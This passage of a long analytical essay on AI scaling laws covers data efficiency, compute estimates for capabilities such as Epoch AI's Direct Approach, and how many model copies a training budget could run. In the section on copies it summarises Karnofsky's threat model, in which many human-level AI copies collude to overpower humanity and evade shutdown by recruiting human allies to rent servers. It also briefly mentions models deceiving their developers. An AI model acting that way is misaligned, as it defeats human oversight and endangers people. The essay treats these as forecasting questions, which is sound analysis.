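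In Nardo's comparison, the runner moved to a better road and left her laces mostly as they were. It is uncertain whether this holds for large models. The biggest runs in the experiment used less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and careful filtering probably matters more to a small model because it has little capacity to waste on bad text. Most of the newer collections are also better selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection can improve the data only so much.

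Researchers have made larger gains when they set out to save data and ignored the cost in compute. Kim and colleagues had reached a factor of 3.75 with 200 million tokens without extrapolating. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with 100 million tokens and a model of 1.8 billion parameters. Their method has three parts:

- They train in short cycles of two passes through the text, raising the learning rate at the start of each cycle and lowering it by the end, and save a copy of the model after every cycle. The jumps in learning rate make the copies differ from one another.
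- After a few cycles, each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before it.
- They combine the copies' predictions, with weights fitted on text that none of the copies trained on.

With 960 passes, the combined model matched what the reference recipe would achieve with about 12.9 times as much text. A conventional ensemble with 256 passes already achieved a gain of about 10 times, so most of the improvement did not come from the new method. The new method's clearer advantage was speed, since it matched that ensemble after about 56 passes.

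The training takes a great deal of compute. By the 6ND approximation, 960 passes take at least 10²¹ FLOP, enough to train a compute-optimal model of 2.9 billion parameters on 59 billion tokens of new text. The results are modest by human standards. By the essay's estimate, a child has heard about 100 million tokens of language by the age of nine. After training on that much text, the combined model got half of a set of grade-school science questions wrong. On PIQA, the test of common sense about physical objects, it scored 68%, compared with 50% for guessing and 82% for Chinchilla.

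It is also unclear whether such gains would hold at trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues fitted separate curves of loss against amount of text for their standard and improved methods. The curves fell at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, which would mean a constant advantage at any scale. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They tested repeated and paraphrased text with models of up to 600 million parameters, and found that using compute to replace data brings diminishing returns as models and datasets grow. They did not test ensembles or stronger weight decay, so both results may be right.

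Making models larger would not close the gap with people either, if the 2022 formula is roughly correct. Unlimited parameters divide a compute-optimal model's loss above the floor by 1 + β/α. A developer who only wants to keep the original loss can let the data penalty grow by that factor, and so cut the text by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β),

which is 8.5 with DeepMind's printed constants and 7.1 with the refit. *The data black hole at the center of AI* rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The formula is unreliable for very large models with little text, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change that conclusion.

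### The human-data anchor

Bio Anchors bases the size of a transformative model on the brain. Nardo suggested basing the amount of training data on human experience instead. Training sets grow faster under the 2022 law, so a forecaster who uses this anchor should expect transformative AI sooner.

Nardo's estimate for one lifetime is

100,000 words a day × 2 tokens a word × 365 days × 50 years = 3.65 billion tokens.

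The printed answer is 5.48 million, and a reader called Maybe_a pointed out that it should be in the billions. But the corrected figure makes the anchor useless for dating anything. GPT-3 had trained on 82 times as much text in 2020, and Nardo's own trend line for past models passes 3.65 billion tokens in early 2017, before GPT-1. Other ways of counting human data give very different totals:

| What counts as human data | Tokens | GPT-3's training text as a multiple |
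|---|---|---|
| Language up to adulthood, at 2,000 words an hour | 200 million | 1,500 |
| Nardo's inputs for 50 years | 3.65 billion | 82 |
| All the senses up to adulthood | tens to hundreds of billions | roughly 1 to 30 |
| Nardo's estimate for two million years of ancestors | 146 trillion | 0.002 |

The 2026 essay's figure for all the senses is disputed. The estimate of 10¹⁵ bits from the discussion of Bio Anchors comes to 50 trillion tokens, which is hundreds or thousands of times more than the essay's figure. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* believed that over 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, which would make the total depend almost entirely on how one converts sight into tokens.

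The evolutionary figure was the only one that the models of 2022 had not reached. Nardo's trend for past models reaches it in January 2030, and the trend for developers who follow the 2022 law reaches it in September 2027. The date moves earlier, as Nardo predicted, but reaching the figure under the 2022 law requires 46 times as much text as Nardo assumed was publicly available.

The anchor also conflicts with the data-efficiency argument. Training a model on as much data as a person receives should give it a person's abilities only if it learns as much from each token as a person does, but Nardo argues that models can improve in future because they now learn much less.

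### Leaving the problem to AI researchers

By 2026, the data-efficiency argument included a new answer to Paradiddle's question of who would find the missing ideas. Forethought expects AI systems to find them. Once these systems match people at AI research, they could enormously speed up progress in AI software without many more chips, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion. Forethought thinks they would probably find methods that learn at least as efficiently as people do. Like Nardo's report, it cites the human brain as evidence that such methods are possible.

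But data-hungry models would have to automate the research first, and Forethought accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay this. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but much less material that demonstrates good research taste, such as judging which experiment is worth running. If training on some research tasks doesn't carry over well to others, companies may have to create training data for most parts of the job.

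Forethought expects two further problems once AI systems are doing the research:

- **New techniques come without a literature.** Models understand transformers from millions of human-written explanations and programs. When an AI system invents a replacement, almost nothing exists for the next model to learn from, and a handful of papers is not enough for an inefficient learner.
- **Data better than human work is harder to make.** Companies can now improve their data by paying experts or adapting existing software. Beyond the level of the best people, AI systems would have to produce the better examples themselves.

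Forethought argues that these problems would slow the process but not stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. It reasons that they would lengthen each round of progress by about the same factor. Suppose successive rounds would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they last 18, 9 and 4.5 months and still get shorter. But if the factor doubled every round, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, all three rounds would take 18 months. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant factor but no measurements, which nobody could make until AI systems reached this stage.

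### Which tasks come first

Nardo was more confident about the order in which AI systems would master tasks. If data is the limit, they should master a task sooner when data for it is plentiful or easy to produce. For example, Nardo wrote that a developer can generate endless elementary mathematics problems, but not endless high school biology questions.

Physical tasks fit this prediction well. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work, although a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even when the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience of the physical world are counted.

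For office work, the supply of data depends partly on what companies will pay. The same essay describes a data industry with billions of dollars in annual revenue, in which hundreds of experts may write examples and marking schemes for a single skill. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. A task that has little data today may have plenty in a year or two if automating it is valuable enough, so a forecaster who looks only at existing text will misjudge the order in which tasks are automated.

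Far more has been written about making AI systems more capable than about alignment, which means making them do what people intend. Nardo concluded that AI systems might learn to do capability research first, leaving less time for them to help with alignment. Nardo suggested compiling and expanding a dataset of alignment research, as Jan Kirchner and colleagues had begun to do.

The larger volume of writing on capability research is a weak basis for this forecast. Much alignment research consists of programming, running experiments and reading papers, which a model can learn from capability research and ordinary software. Both literatures contain few examples of good judgement about what to study. If Forethought is right about new techniques, the capability literature will also become less useful once AI systems move beyond the methods it describes.

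A better reason for the same worry is that capability results are easier to check. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that automated researchers could test many improvements to training text directly, by training models on different collections and comparing the results. It is much harder to test whether a model would still behave well given a chance to deceive its developers. Reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to check, so it may favour capability research even if alignment researchers write much more.

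### Private data

Nardo argued that once public text runs out, whoever holds private text gains the advantage. The winners would include Facebook, Google and Apple, and the losers would include OpenAI, DeepMind and the open research group EleutherAI. Governments would benefit to the extent that they were willing and able to take data from their citizens, which favoured China over the European Union. Nardo saw one benefit for AI governance, which was that coordination would be easier because only about a dozen organisations held private text on this scale and they knew each other.

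A reader, ESRogs, objected that Google owned DeepMind. Nardo replied that little information seemed to pass between the two companies and that sharing private data might be illegal. The following year, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, which removed the barrier to sharing information but not the possible legal one.

The clearest evidence against the forecast is that OpenAI has remained among the leading developers although it had no social network or search engine to draw on. The same is true of Anthropic. Public text lasted longer than Nardo assumed, so the forecast's conditions have not been fully met. But developers also found that they could buy or generate much of the data they needed, so money and compute can partly replace a store of private messages.

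An advantage in data is also hard to keep. *The data black hole at the center of AI* cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. It attributes this to easy distillation, since anyone who pays for access to a model can train another model on its answers. Private training data would then leak out through the product. The essay treats the short lag as evidence that data drives progress, because competitors cannot copy training methods through distillation. But published research and staff who change jobs could also help competitors catch up. Either way, Nardo's small group of data holders would have trouble controlling the pace of progress by agreement.

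Private data may matter more when companies try to automate particular jobs. The businesses that do the work own the useful records, and many refuse to let AI companies train on them for fear of helping competitors. Forethought expects deals in which only the firm that supplies the records can use the model trained on them. It also expects that once one company in a competitive industry accepts such a deal, the others will find it hard to refuse. If they do refuse, a lack of data could still delay automation in those industries long after AI systems become capable of learning the work.

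## Estimating the compute needed for a given capability

The supply of data affects which tasks AI systems learn first, but to forecast a date, one also has to estimate how much compute an ability takes. Bio Anchors based that estimate on the size of the brain. Other forecasters started from performance, measured by loss, test scores or how long a model's writing can pass for a person's. In their forecasts, the 2022 law lowered the amount of compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

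### The saving on PaLM

Nardo's claim that Google wasted $9 million of PaLM's $12 million training cost comes from this kind of calculation. Nardo put PaLM's training text at 585 billion tokens, for which the 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.94. A model with 45 billion parameters and 1.75 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with 25.1% of the compute.

Google actually trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens. With that figure and DeepMind's printed constants, the calculation goes as follows:

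1. PaLM's predicted loss is 0.234 above the floor of 1.69, with 0.042 from too few parameters and 0.192 from too little text.
2. At the cheapest split, the parameter penalty is β/α, or 0.82, times the data penalty. The same total of 0.234 then divides into 0.106 and 0.128.
3. Those penalties correspond to 35 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens.
4. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives 1.16 × 10²³, compared with 4.21 × 10²³ for PaLM, so the cheaper model needs 27.5% of the compute.

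The extra text increases the compute needed to train PaLM, but it also makes PaLM better. The lower-compute model therefore needs more compute to match it, and the ratio between the two hardly changes. The choice of constants affects the ratio far more.

| Basis of the calculation | Parameters | Tokens | Share of PaLM's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nardo's figures | 45 billion | 1.75 trillion | 25% |
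| Correct token count, printed constants | 35 billion | 3.3 trillion | 27.5% |
| The same, at 20 tokens per parameter | 84 billion | 1.7 trillion | 33% |
| Correct token count, refitted constants | 117 billion | 2.1 trillion | 58% |

The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted in 2024 imply that Google could have saved about 42% of the compute, or $5 million of the $12 million, rather than three quarters of the budget.

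These savings assume that Google wanted only to reach PaLM's loss. A developer with a fixed budget would more likely use all of it to get a better model. With PaLM's full compute and the best split between parameters and training text, the predicted loss falls by 0.042 under the printed constants and by 0.012 under the refit. The savings would be larger for Megatron-Turing NLG than for PaLM, because it had even less text for its size, and close to zero for Chinchilla.

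A forecaster can turn such a saving into an earlier date only if models with the same loss have the same abilities. PaLM has 15 times as many parameters as the 35-billion-parameter model that would match its loss, and the formula doesn't show whether the two would do equally well on anything besides predicting text.

### From test scores to compute

Lukas Finnveden had made that assumption explicit two years earlier in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), which forecast how larger versions of GPT-3 would do on standard tests. He used the scores that OpenAI had published for eight models of different sizes. OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, far more than the 2020 law recommended for the small ones, so the small models were unusually good for their size. Simply plotting scores against model size and extending the line would have understated how much a larger, well-balanced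 model gains.

Finnveden went through the loss instead:

1. Rescale each test so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means the best achievable score, then average within each of 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension.
2. Plot the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss.
3. Extend the trend, once as a straight line and once as an S-curve that flattens near the top.
4. Use a scaling law to find the parameters and tokens that reach each loss most cheaply, and multiply them by six to get the compute.

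The second step requires that a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little text score about equally if their losses are equal. Finnveden was willing to assume this because he expected deviations on individual tests to average out.

Scores in most categories rose at similar rates, but in arithmetic and unscrambling words, models made no progress at first and then improved quickly. Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020. He thought 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. After allowing for better software and possible shortages, such as of data, he lowered this estimate to $10 billion to $100 billion, and he expected cheaper chips to cut it another tenfold within five to ten years. A model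 with near-perfect scores could probably automate customer service and much of the work of a personal or research assistant, but not most of the economy.

### What the 2022 law changed in that forecast

Like Rohin Shah, Finnveden thought the DeepMind paper implied earlier dates for forecasts based on performance and later dates for Bio Anchors. In his copy of Bio Anchors, the median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

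One reader estimated the change by overlaying graphs from the DeepMind paper and extending the lines. Judging by eye, the reader found that performance requiring 10²⁷ FLOP under the 2020 law would require only 10²⁵ under the new one. That would mean one paper had moved the two forecasting methods apart by more than four orders of magnitude. It also implied that near-perfect scores would need only about ten times the compute of the day. The reader found this implausible and therefore trusted the extrapolation less.

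Finnveden replied that the graph exaggerated the correction, because his forecast had never relied on the slow growth in data that the 2020 law is known for. Because Kaplan and colleagues had warned that this growth could not last, he had used their other formula, for models trained until they stop improving, and assumed that models above about a trillion parameters would learn all they could in a single pass. Minimizing compute under that formula makes tokens grow as N^0.74, between the 2020 law and the 2022 law. A thousandfold increase in compute then divides up like this:

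| Rule | Growth in parameters | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 law | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| Finnveden's choice | 53 times | 19 times |
| 2022 law | 32 times | 32 times |

Finnveden had already accounted for much of the shift toward more text. To calculate the rest, he needed to convert losses from one paper into losses from the other, but he couldn't do this directly because the two sets of losses are not comparable.

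The 2022 formula's floor of 1.69 caused some confusion, since Finnveden had seen an estimate of about 0.7 for a perfect predictor. Other readers worked out that the two figures were in different units. The estimate of 0.7 was per character, while DeepMind's loss is in natural-log units per token. A token covers a little over four characters, so 1.69 is 2.44 bits per token, or about 0.58 bits per character. Teams also cut text into tokens differently. On the same sample of web pages, the GPT-3 method averages 4.36 characters per token and another common method averages 4.18, so the same quality of prediction gives losses per token about 4% apart. That is larger than the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla under the 2022 formula.

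In May 2023 Finnveden used an indirect method. For each GPT-3 model, he took the reported loss, worked out the parameters and tokens that would reach it with the least compute under the older formula, and put those numbers into the 2022 formula. This assumes that OpenAI and DeepMind were about equally good at training a model when both used the older split between parameters and tokens. Compared with entering each model's real size and token count, this method changes the compute figure by a factor of about 1.6 for GPT-3 itself and about four for the smallest models.

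The new graph showed faster projected progress, although it included no new test results. Finnveden read it as showing that an average score of 90% would take about ten times more compute, and 95% about a thousand times more. He also added newer models. PaLM 2, whose size and token count came from a press leak, was roughly on the trend. So was GPT-4, but OpenAI had published its scores on only four of the more than 20 tests. It beat the projection on grade-school science questions, matched it on one test and fell short on the other two.

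GPT-4's agreement with the trend is modest support for estimating capability from loss, since the four tests were already close to saturated and Finnveden had expected better algorithms to put GPT-4 above the trend line. The results also show that the cautious 2020 forecast was too slow for some tests. GPT-4 used about 66 times GPT-3's estimated compute, and Finnveden had expected to be somewhat surprised if even a hundredfold increase brought near-perfect scores.

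High test scores don't establish how capable a system is outside the tests. Finnveden noted that models often solve tests by using statistical patterns in the questions, and that researchers keep replacing easy tests with harder ones. A forecaster who wants to estimate when transformative AI will arrive needs a target that doesn't change as the tests do.

### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI asked how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing an expert could not tell from a person's. They called their method the Direct Approach because it works from the scaling law without using the brain as a reference.

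The method assumes that a model nobody can distinguish from a competent person must be competent, since any weakness would reveal the difference. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Nearly all games end sooner, so the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. But a program can also play brilliantly in a way no human would, so the method gives an upper limit on the compute required.

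The loss formula provides the measure of distinguishability. A predictor's average loss is the unpredictability of the text itself plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. Barnett and Besiroglu interpret the formula's floor, E, as the unpredictability and its two penalties, A/N^α + B/D^β, as the divergence. The divergence is also the average evidence that each token gives a perfect judge about who wrote the text.

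From there the calculation has four steps:

1. **Find how much evidence a judge needs.** A judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence needs odds of nine to one, and ln 9 is 2.2. One verdict in ten is wrong, so the average evidence in the right direction is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76.
2. **Divide by the evidence per token.** Chinchilla's penalties add up to 0.247, so a perfect judge would recognize its text after about seven tokens. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* states the general rule, that halving this part of the loss doubles the time the judge needs.
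3. **Allow for human judges.** People miss most of the statistical evidence, so the method multiplies the number of tokens by a slowdown factor. Epoch AI polled its own staff and used a median of 53, which raises Chinchilla's seven tokens to about 380, or nearly 300 words.
4. **Choose a length and work backwards.** Epoch AI took scientific research as the task, and an average paper has about 5,600 tokens. For a person to need that many, the penalties must fall to 1.76 × 53 / 5,600, or 0.017. The 2022 law then gives the cheapest training run that reaches this.

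With the printed constants, the compute needed is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than 40,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. This result is extremely sensitive to the inputs, because halving the penalties requires about 91 times as much compute. The table keeps the 5,600 tokens fixed and varies only the slowdown factor, using the middle and both ends of the poll's 70% probability interval.

| Slowdown factor | Compute, printed constants | Compute, refitted constants |
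|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 1 × 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³³ |
| 53 | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 290 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁵ |

The last figure is below the estimated compute of GPT-4, which has not transformed the economy. Barnett and Besiroglu had described an experiment that could narrow the range. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would be rewarded for speed and well-judged confidence. Comparing their speed with the perfect judge's would then give the slowdown factor.

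### The dates it produced

In his blog post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett took 10⁴⁰ FLOP as a reasonable hard upper limit and 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP as his central estimate, assuming 2022 algorithms. A reader put the ends of the central range into Tom Davidson's model and got dates from 2029 to 2044, or 2027 to 2033 with faster software progress.

Epoch AI later published a full forecast that combined the compute requirement with projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. It lowered the probability of requirements near the amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI. It also moved every estimate closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, by shrinking the distance in orders of magnitude to five sevenths of its original value, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. Epoch AI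 intended this second adjustment to turn an upper limit into a best guess, but the factor of five sevenths was a judgement.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability of transformative AI by 2030 | 57% |
| By 2050 | 85% |
| By 2100 | 91% |
| Median year | 2029 |
| Years at 10% and 90% probability | 2025 and 2084 |

Epoch AI warned that these figures came from an extrapolation and were not its considered view. When Barnett introduced the method, he wrote that it would most likely prove useless for predicting when transformative AI would arrive, although he thought the existing forecasting models were probably worse.

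Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for AI, tested the forecast in May 2024. Seemingly reasonable changes to the slowdown factor and the text length moved the median a few decades later. Changes in the other direction hardly mattered, because the model was already built on the assumption that transformative AI had not arrived. The group also put the refitted constants into an earlier version of the code and got shorter timelines because, as the table above shows, the refit cuts the compute requirement by a factor of about 120 at the middle slowdown factor.

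### Whether the upper limit is really a limit

The method requires a very precise estimate of the floor of the loss. A paper-length text requires penalties of 0.017, but DeepMind estimated the floor at 1.69 and the refit gives 1.82, a difference nearly eight times as large. One of Barnett's readers objected that the floor might be only the best this type of network could do on this collection of text, rather than the true unpredictability of text. Barnett answered that the two should agree for a sufficiently flexible network, but conceded that real networks fall short, for instance because they can only take in a passage of limited length.

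If the reader is right, the calculation gives no upper limit on the compute needed. Suppose the true loss floor is just 0.02 below the fitted one. The average human judge would then be able to identify even an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text after about 4,700 tokens, before the end of the paper.

Readers also doubted that the length of a finished paper is the right length to test. A one-line equation that describes some part of nature may take years to find, and most of that work doesn't appear in the text. Research also involves experiments, and a model that has only read about experiments may never learn what it would have learned by running them. Barnett agreed with much of this. He said he was trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long passages, and that scientific or economic effects might take longer.

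Another problem was that DeepMind fitted its constants to general text. Training on more of it may lower a model's average loss without making the model any better at science. Barnett said he would have liked to use a scaling law for scientific papers, but he did not have one.

These objections suggest that the estimate could be too low. It could also be far too high, because a judge may recognize a model by its style even when its reasoning is good. Companies have since moved toward reasoning training, which doesn't require models to write like people. Epoch AI had guessed that this upper limit was at most a few orders of magnitude above the real requirement, as long as the main approach to AI remained the same.

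The Direct Approach is easier to test than Bio Anchors, since anyone can apply it to a game or a simpler writing task and compare the result with the compute that developers needed. So far it has added little to forecasts of when a capability will arrive, because most of its answer depends on a factor that Epoch AI took from a staff poll and on a loss floor that researchers don't know precisely enough.

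### A Chinchilla with 10 trillion parameters

Soon after the DeepMind paper, people on AI safety forums asked what a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost and do if developers trained it by the new law. Some had heard that such a model would be frightening. At 20 tokens per parameter, it needs 200 trillion tokens, and

C = 6 × 10¹³ × (2 × 10¹⁴) = 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

One participant estimated the cost of training a model with 143 times Chinchilla's parameters on 143 times as much text. The participant guessed that Chinchilla had cost $1 million to $5 million, multiplied that by about 20,000, and got $20 billion to $120 billion. Epoch AI's 2023 figure of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gives $30 billion. The participant thought that much text did not exist, and suggested making the model 143 times larger but only doubling the data, which would cost $286 million to $1.43 billion.

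Another participant tried to estimate how much text Google could get. Posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, came to about 3 trillion tokens over ten years. The participant guessed social media's share of everything online and arrived at a total of about 300 trillion tokens. Two years later, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of text at the same figure. A 10-trillion-parameter model would need two thirds of it.

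The compute needed is 26 times the estimate for Grok 3, the largest of the 2023 to 2025 training runs compared earlier. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, a developer would reach that level about two years after Grok 3, in early 2027, though growth has become less regular.

Under the formula, the model's penalties would total 0.056 with the printed constants or 0.027 with the refit, down from 0.247 or 0.157 for Chinchilla. Under the Direct Approach, with the middle slowdown factor, a person would need to read about 1,700 or 3,500 tokens to recognize the model's writing, which is the length of a long blog post but shorter than the average scientific paper. The slowdown factor is so uncertain that this estimate is a weak reason for either comfort or alarm.

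*Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) focused more on cost. It reported great uncertainty about how much scale general AI would need, and warned that even with 10 trillion to 100 trillion parameters, training costs could prevent models from becoming reliable enough to deploy. One of the challenges it listed was to train a model of N parameters at a cost nearly proportional to N, instead of the N² that the 2022 law implies.

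### Forecasting without the loss

Finnveden's method and the Direct Approach both need a link between loss and ability. One of Barnett's readers, who had used the 2022 formula to predict GPT-4's performance, provided some evidence for this link by finding that calculated losses corresponded well with MMLU scores. But any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score, and the curve relating loss to score adds further error.

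In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple skipped the intermediate step and fitted test scores directly to training compute. They found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law on several popular tests, and they report that this method extrapolates better than using the intermediate step. To take an invented example, if each tenfold increase in compute halved −ln(accuracy), a model that started at 50% would reach 71%, 84% and then 92% after three such increases. The gains shrink near 100% without a separately fitted S-curve.

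Forecasts of transformative AI have also moved away from using loss. Davidson's model takes the required compute as an input, which the user must justify. METR's measurements of task length don't require a figure for loss or training compute. They also capture the effect of reasoning training, which loss measured on ordinary text can miss.

Researchers still design pretraining mainly by using loss, and they also use it to compare training recipes and measure how much a model learns from each token. The balance between parameters and text matters even in the direct method, because the power law that Krajewski and colleagues found holds at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. A forecaster who uses it still has to know what ratio developers will choose.

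## Smaller models and the cost of running many copies

A smaller model trained on more text needs less computation for each token it produces, so a developer can run more copies of it on the same chips. Safety forecasters care about this because many fairly capable systems could be as dangerous as one very capable system.

### Several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, made this argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Other writers had concentrated on AI far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky argued that systems merely as capable as people could still overpower humanity if they worked together to do so, because there could be so many of them. He left aside whether they would have that goal.

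His estimate takes its inputs from Bio Anchors and assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036:

1. Training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP. This is about ten times the compute that Bio Anchors expected to be available in 2036.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about a tenth of the central estimate in Bio Anchors.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The compute that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year.

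That is over a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run on less computation. He responded to the objection that people could switch off the servers by arguing that so many systems would probably find somewhere safe to run, for example by recruiting human allies to rent servers for them.

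The number of copies that the training compute could run depends on how much more compute it takes to train a system than to run it. In Bio Anchors, a longer horizon increases the compute needed to train a model but not the compute needed to run it. When Cotra later gave more weight to a horizon of about one second, she forecast that transformative AI would arrive earlier, but she also implicitly reduced the number of copies. For a model of a given size, cutting the training compute by a factor of 32 cuts the number of copies that compute could run by the same factor.

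### Three tokens of output for each token of training

Training takes about 6N operations per token, and running the model takes about 2N. The compute used for training therefore buys

C / 2N = 6ND / 2N = 3D

tokens of output. Whatever the model's size, its training compute could run it for three times as many tokens as it was trained on. The same holds for a mixture of experts, since both costs depend on the active parameters.

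A scaling law that calls for more training text also implies that a model can generate more output with the same amount of compute used to train it. This output grows as C^0.27 under the 2020 law and as C^0.5 under the 2022 law, where C is the training compute.

Suppose each copy runs continuously for a year at 10 tokens per second, producing 316 million tokens. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute could generate 900 billion, enough to run about 2,900 copies for the year. Chinchilla's training compute could generate 4.2 trillion, enough for about 13,000 copies. The table extends the calculation to larger budgets. Its 2020 column starts from GPT-3's actual size and token count, and its 2022 column uses 20 tokens per parameter.

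| Training compute (FLOP) | Copies for a year, 2020 law | Copies for a year, 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²³ (Gopher) | 3,400 | 13,000 |
| 4.6 × 10²⁶ (estimate for Grok 3) | 20,000 | 370,000 |
| 10²⁸ | 47,000 | 1.7 million |
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky's figure) | 160,000 | 17 million |

At Karnofsky's budget, the 2022 law gives about a hundred times as many copies as the 2020 law, but still far fewer than the 300 million he estimated. Most of the remaining gap comes from the speed at which each copy is assumed to run. A compute-optimal model for 10³⁰ FLOP has 91 trillion parameters, and running it at 10 tokens per second takes 18 times the 10¹⁴ FLOP per second that Karnofsky assumed. At one token per second, which is closer to the pace Cotra used, the same compute runs about 170 million copies, within a factor of two of Karnofsky's estimate.

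A forecaster who fixes the model's size, as Bio Anchors does, also predicts more copies under the 2022 law. If training turns out to need ten times as much compute, each copy still takes the same amount of compute to run, so the hardware that did the training can run ten times as many copies. On this view, the DeepMind result delays transformative AI but makes its arrival more abrupt, because a developer with enough hardware to train the model can also run more copies of it.

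*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* applied the 2022 scaling law to a model trained with a large fraction of the world's chips. It estimated that the training budget could produce at least 20 million tokens per second, equivalent to 2 million copies each producing 10 tokens per second. It therefore expected many weaker systems to be at work before any system is broadly better than human experts.

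In spring 2022, the commentator who predicted that models would stop growing also expected a more immediate drop in the cost of running services like GPT-3, to a third or less for the same quality. The loss formula supports this. A compute-optimal model with GPT-3's predicted loss would have about 32 billion parameters under DeepMind's printed constants and 40 billion under the refit, so each token would cost roughly a fifth as much as with GPT-3.

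### What the count leaves out

The formula counts only arithmetic, but a chip generating text often spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips needs about 0.9 milliseconds to read them all, whether it is generating one answer or several hundred at once.

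Companies therefore process many requests together (batching). The "copies" in Karnofsky's estimate would mostly share one set of parameters in memory, each with its own conversation. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, adding users makes the rack more efficient up to about 870 at once, if each has given the model 8,000 tokens to read. After that, the speed of arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only slows everyone down.

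Long conversations reduce this advantage. Each time the model writes a token, it has to reread stored intermediate results for every earlier token, and users generally cannot share these results. With 25,000 tokens to read, the limit falls from about 870 users to 130. This matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser, because they accumulate a lot of text as they work.

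The number of copies also depends heavily on how efficiently the chips are used. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* that training typically uses 40% to 60% of a chip's theoretical speed, while generating text can use as little as 1%. If generation were 50 times less efficient than training, Chinchilla's 13,000 copies would shrink to about 270. That is a bad case, and generating text in large batches is much more efficient. When Epoch AI compared its idealised figures with real tests, the estimated output of a rack fell only from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

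Some omissions make the estimated number of copies too low. A company can store parameters less precisely after training, which makes them quicker to read and process. Training also usually takes less than a year. If a run lasts 100 days, as GPT-4's reportedly did, the same chips can run 3.7 times as many copies at once as the one-year figure implies.

### Training longer to save on running costs

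To decide how far to overtrain a model, a developer has to minimise training and running costs together, and Sardana and colleagues worked out how. They fixed the loss that the finished model must reach, then searched for the cheapest combination of parameters and training tokens. The quantity to minimise is

6 × N × D + 2 × N × D(run),

where D(run) is the number of tokens that the model will read and write for its users over its lifetime. There is no simple formula for the answer, so they found it numerically.

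In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text saves 17% of the total compute. The table reconstructs this example from DeepMind's unrounded constants, which give a saving of about 16%.

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
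|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 620 billion | 1.33 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²² | 5.6 × 10²² |
| Running compute (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total (FLOP) | 10.0 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²² |

The saving grows the more a model is used. For a model that matches the quality of a 30-billion-parameter one and will process 10 trillion tokens in use, Sardana and colleagues recommend training 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%. If the model will process far fewer tokens in use than in training, the ordinary compute-optimal split is nearly the best.

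These figures rely on constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected, and the correction strengthens the case for overtraining. With the corrected constants, a smaller model needs less extra training text to match a larger one, so going from 13 billion to 7 billion parameters at equal quality saves about 28% instead of 17%.

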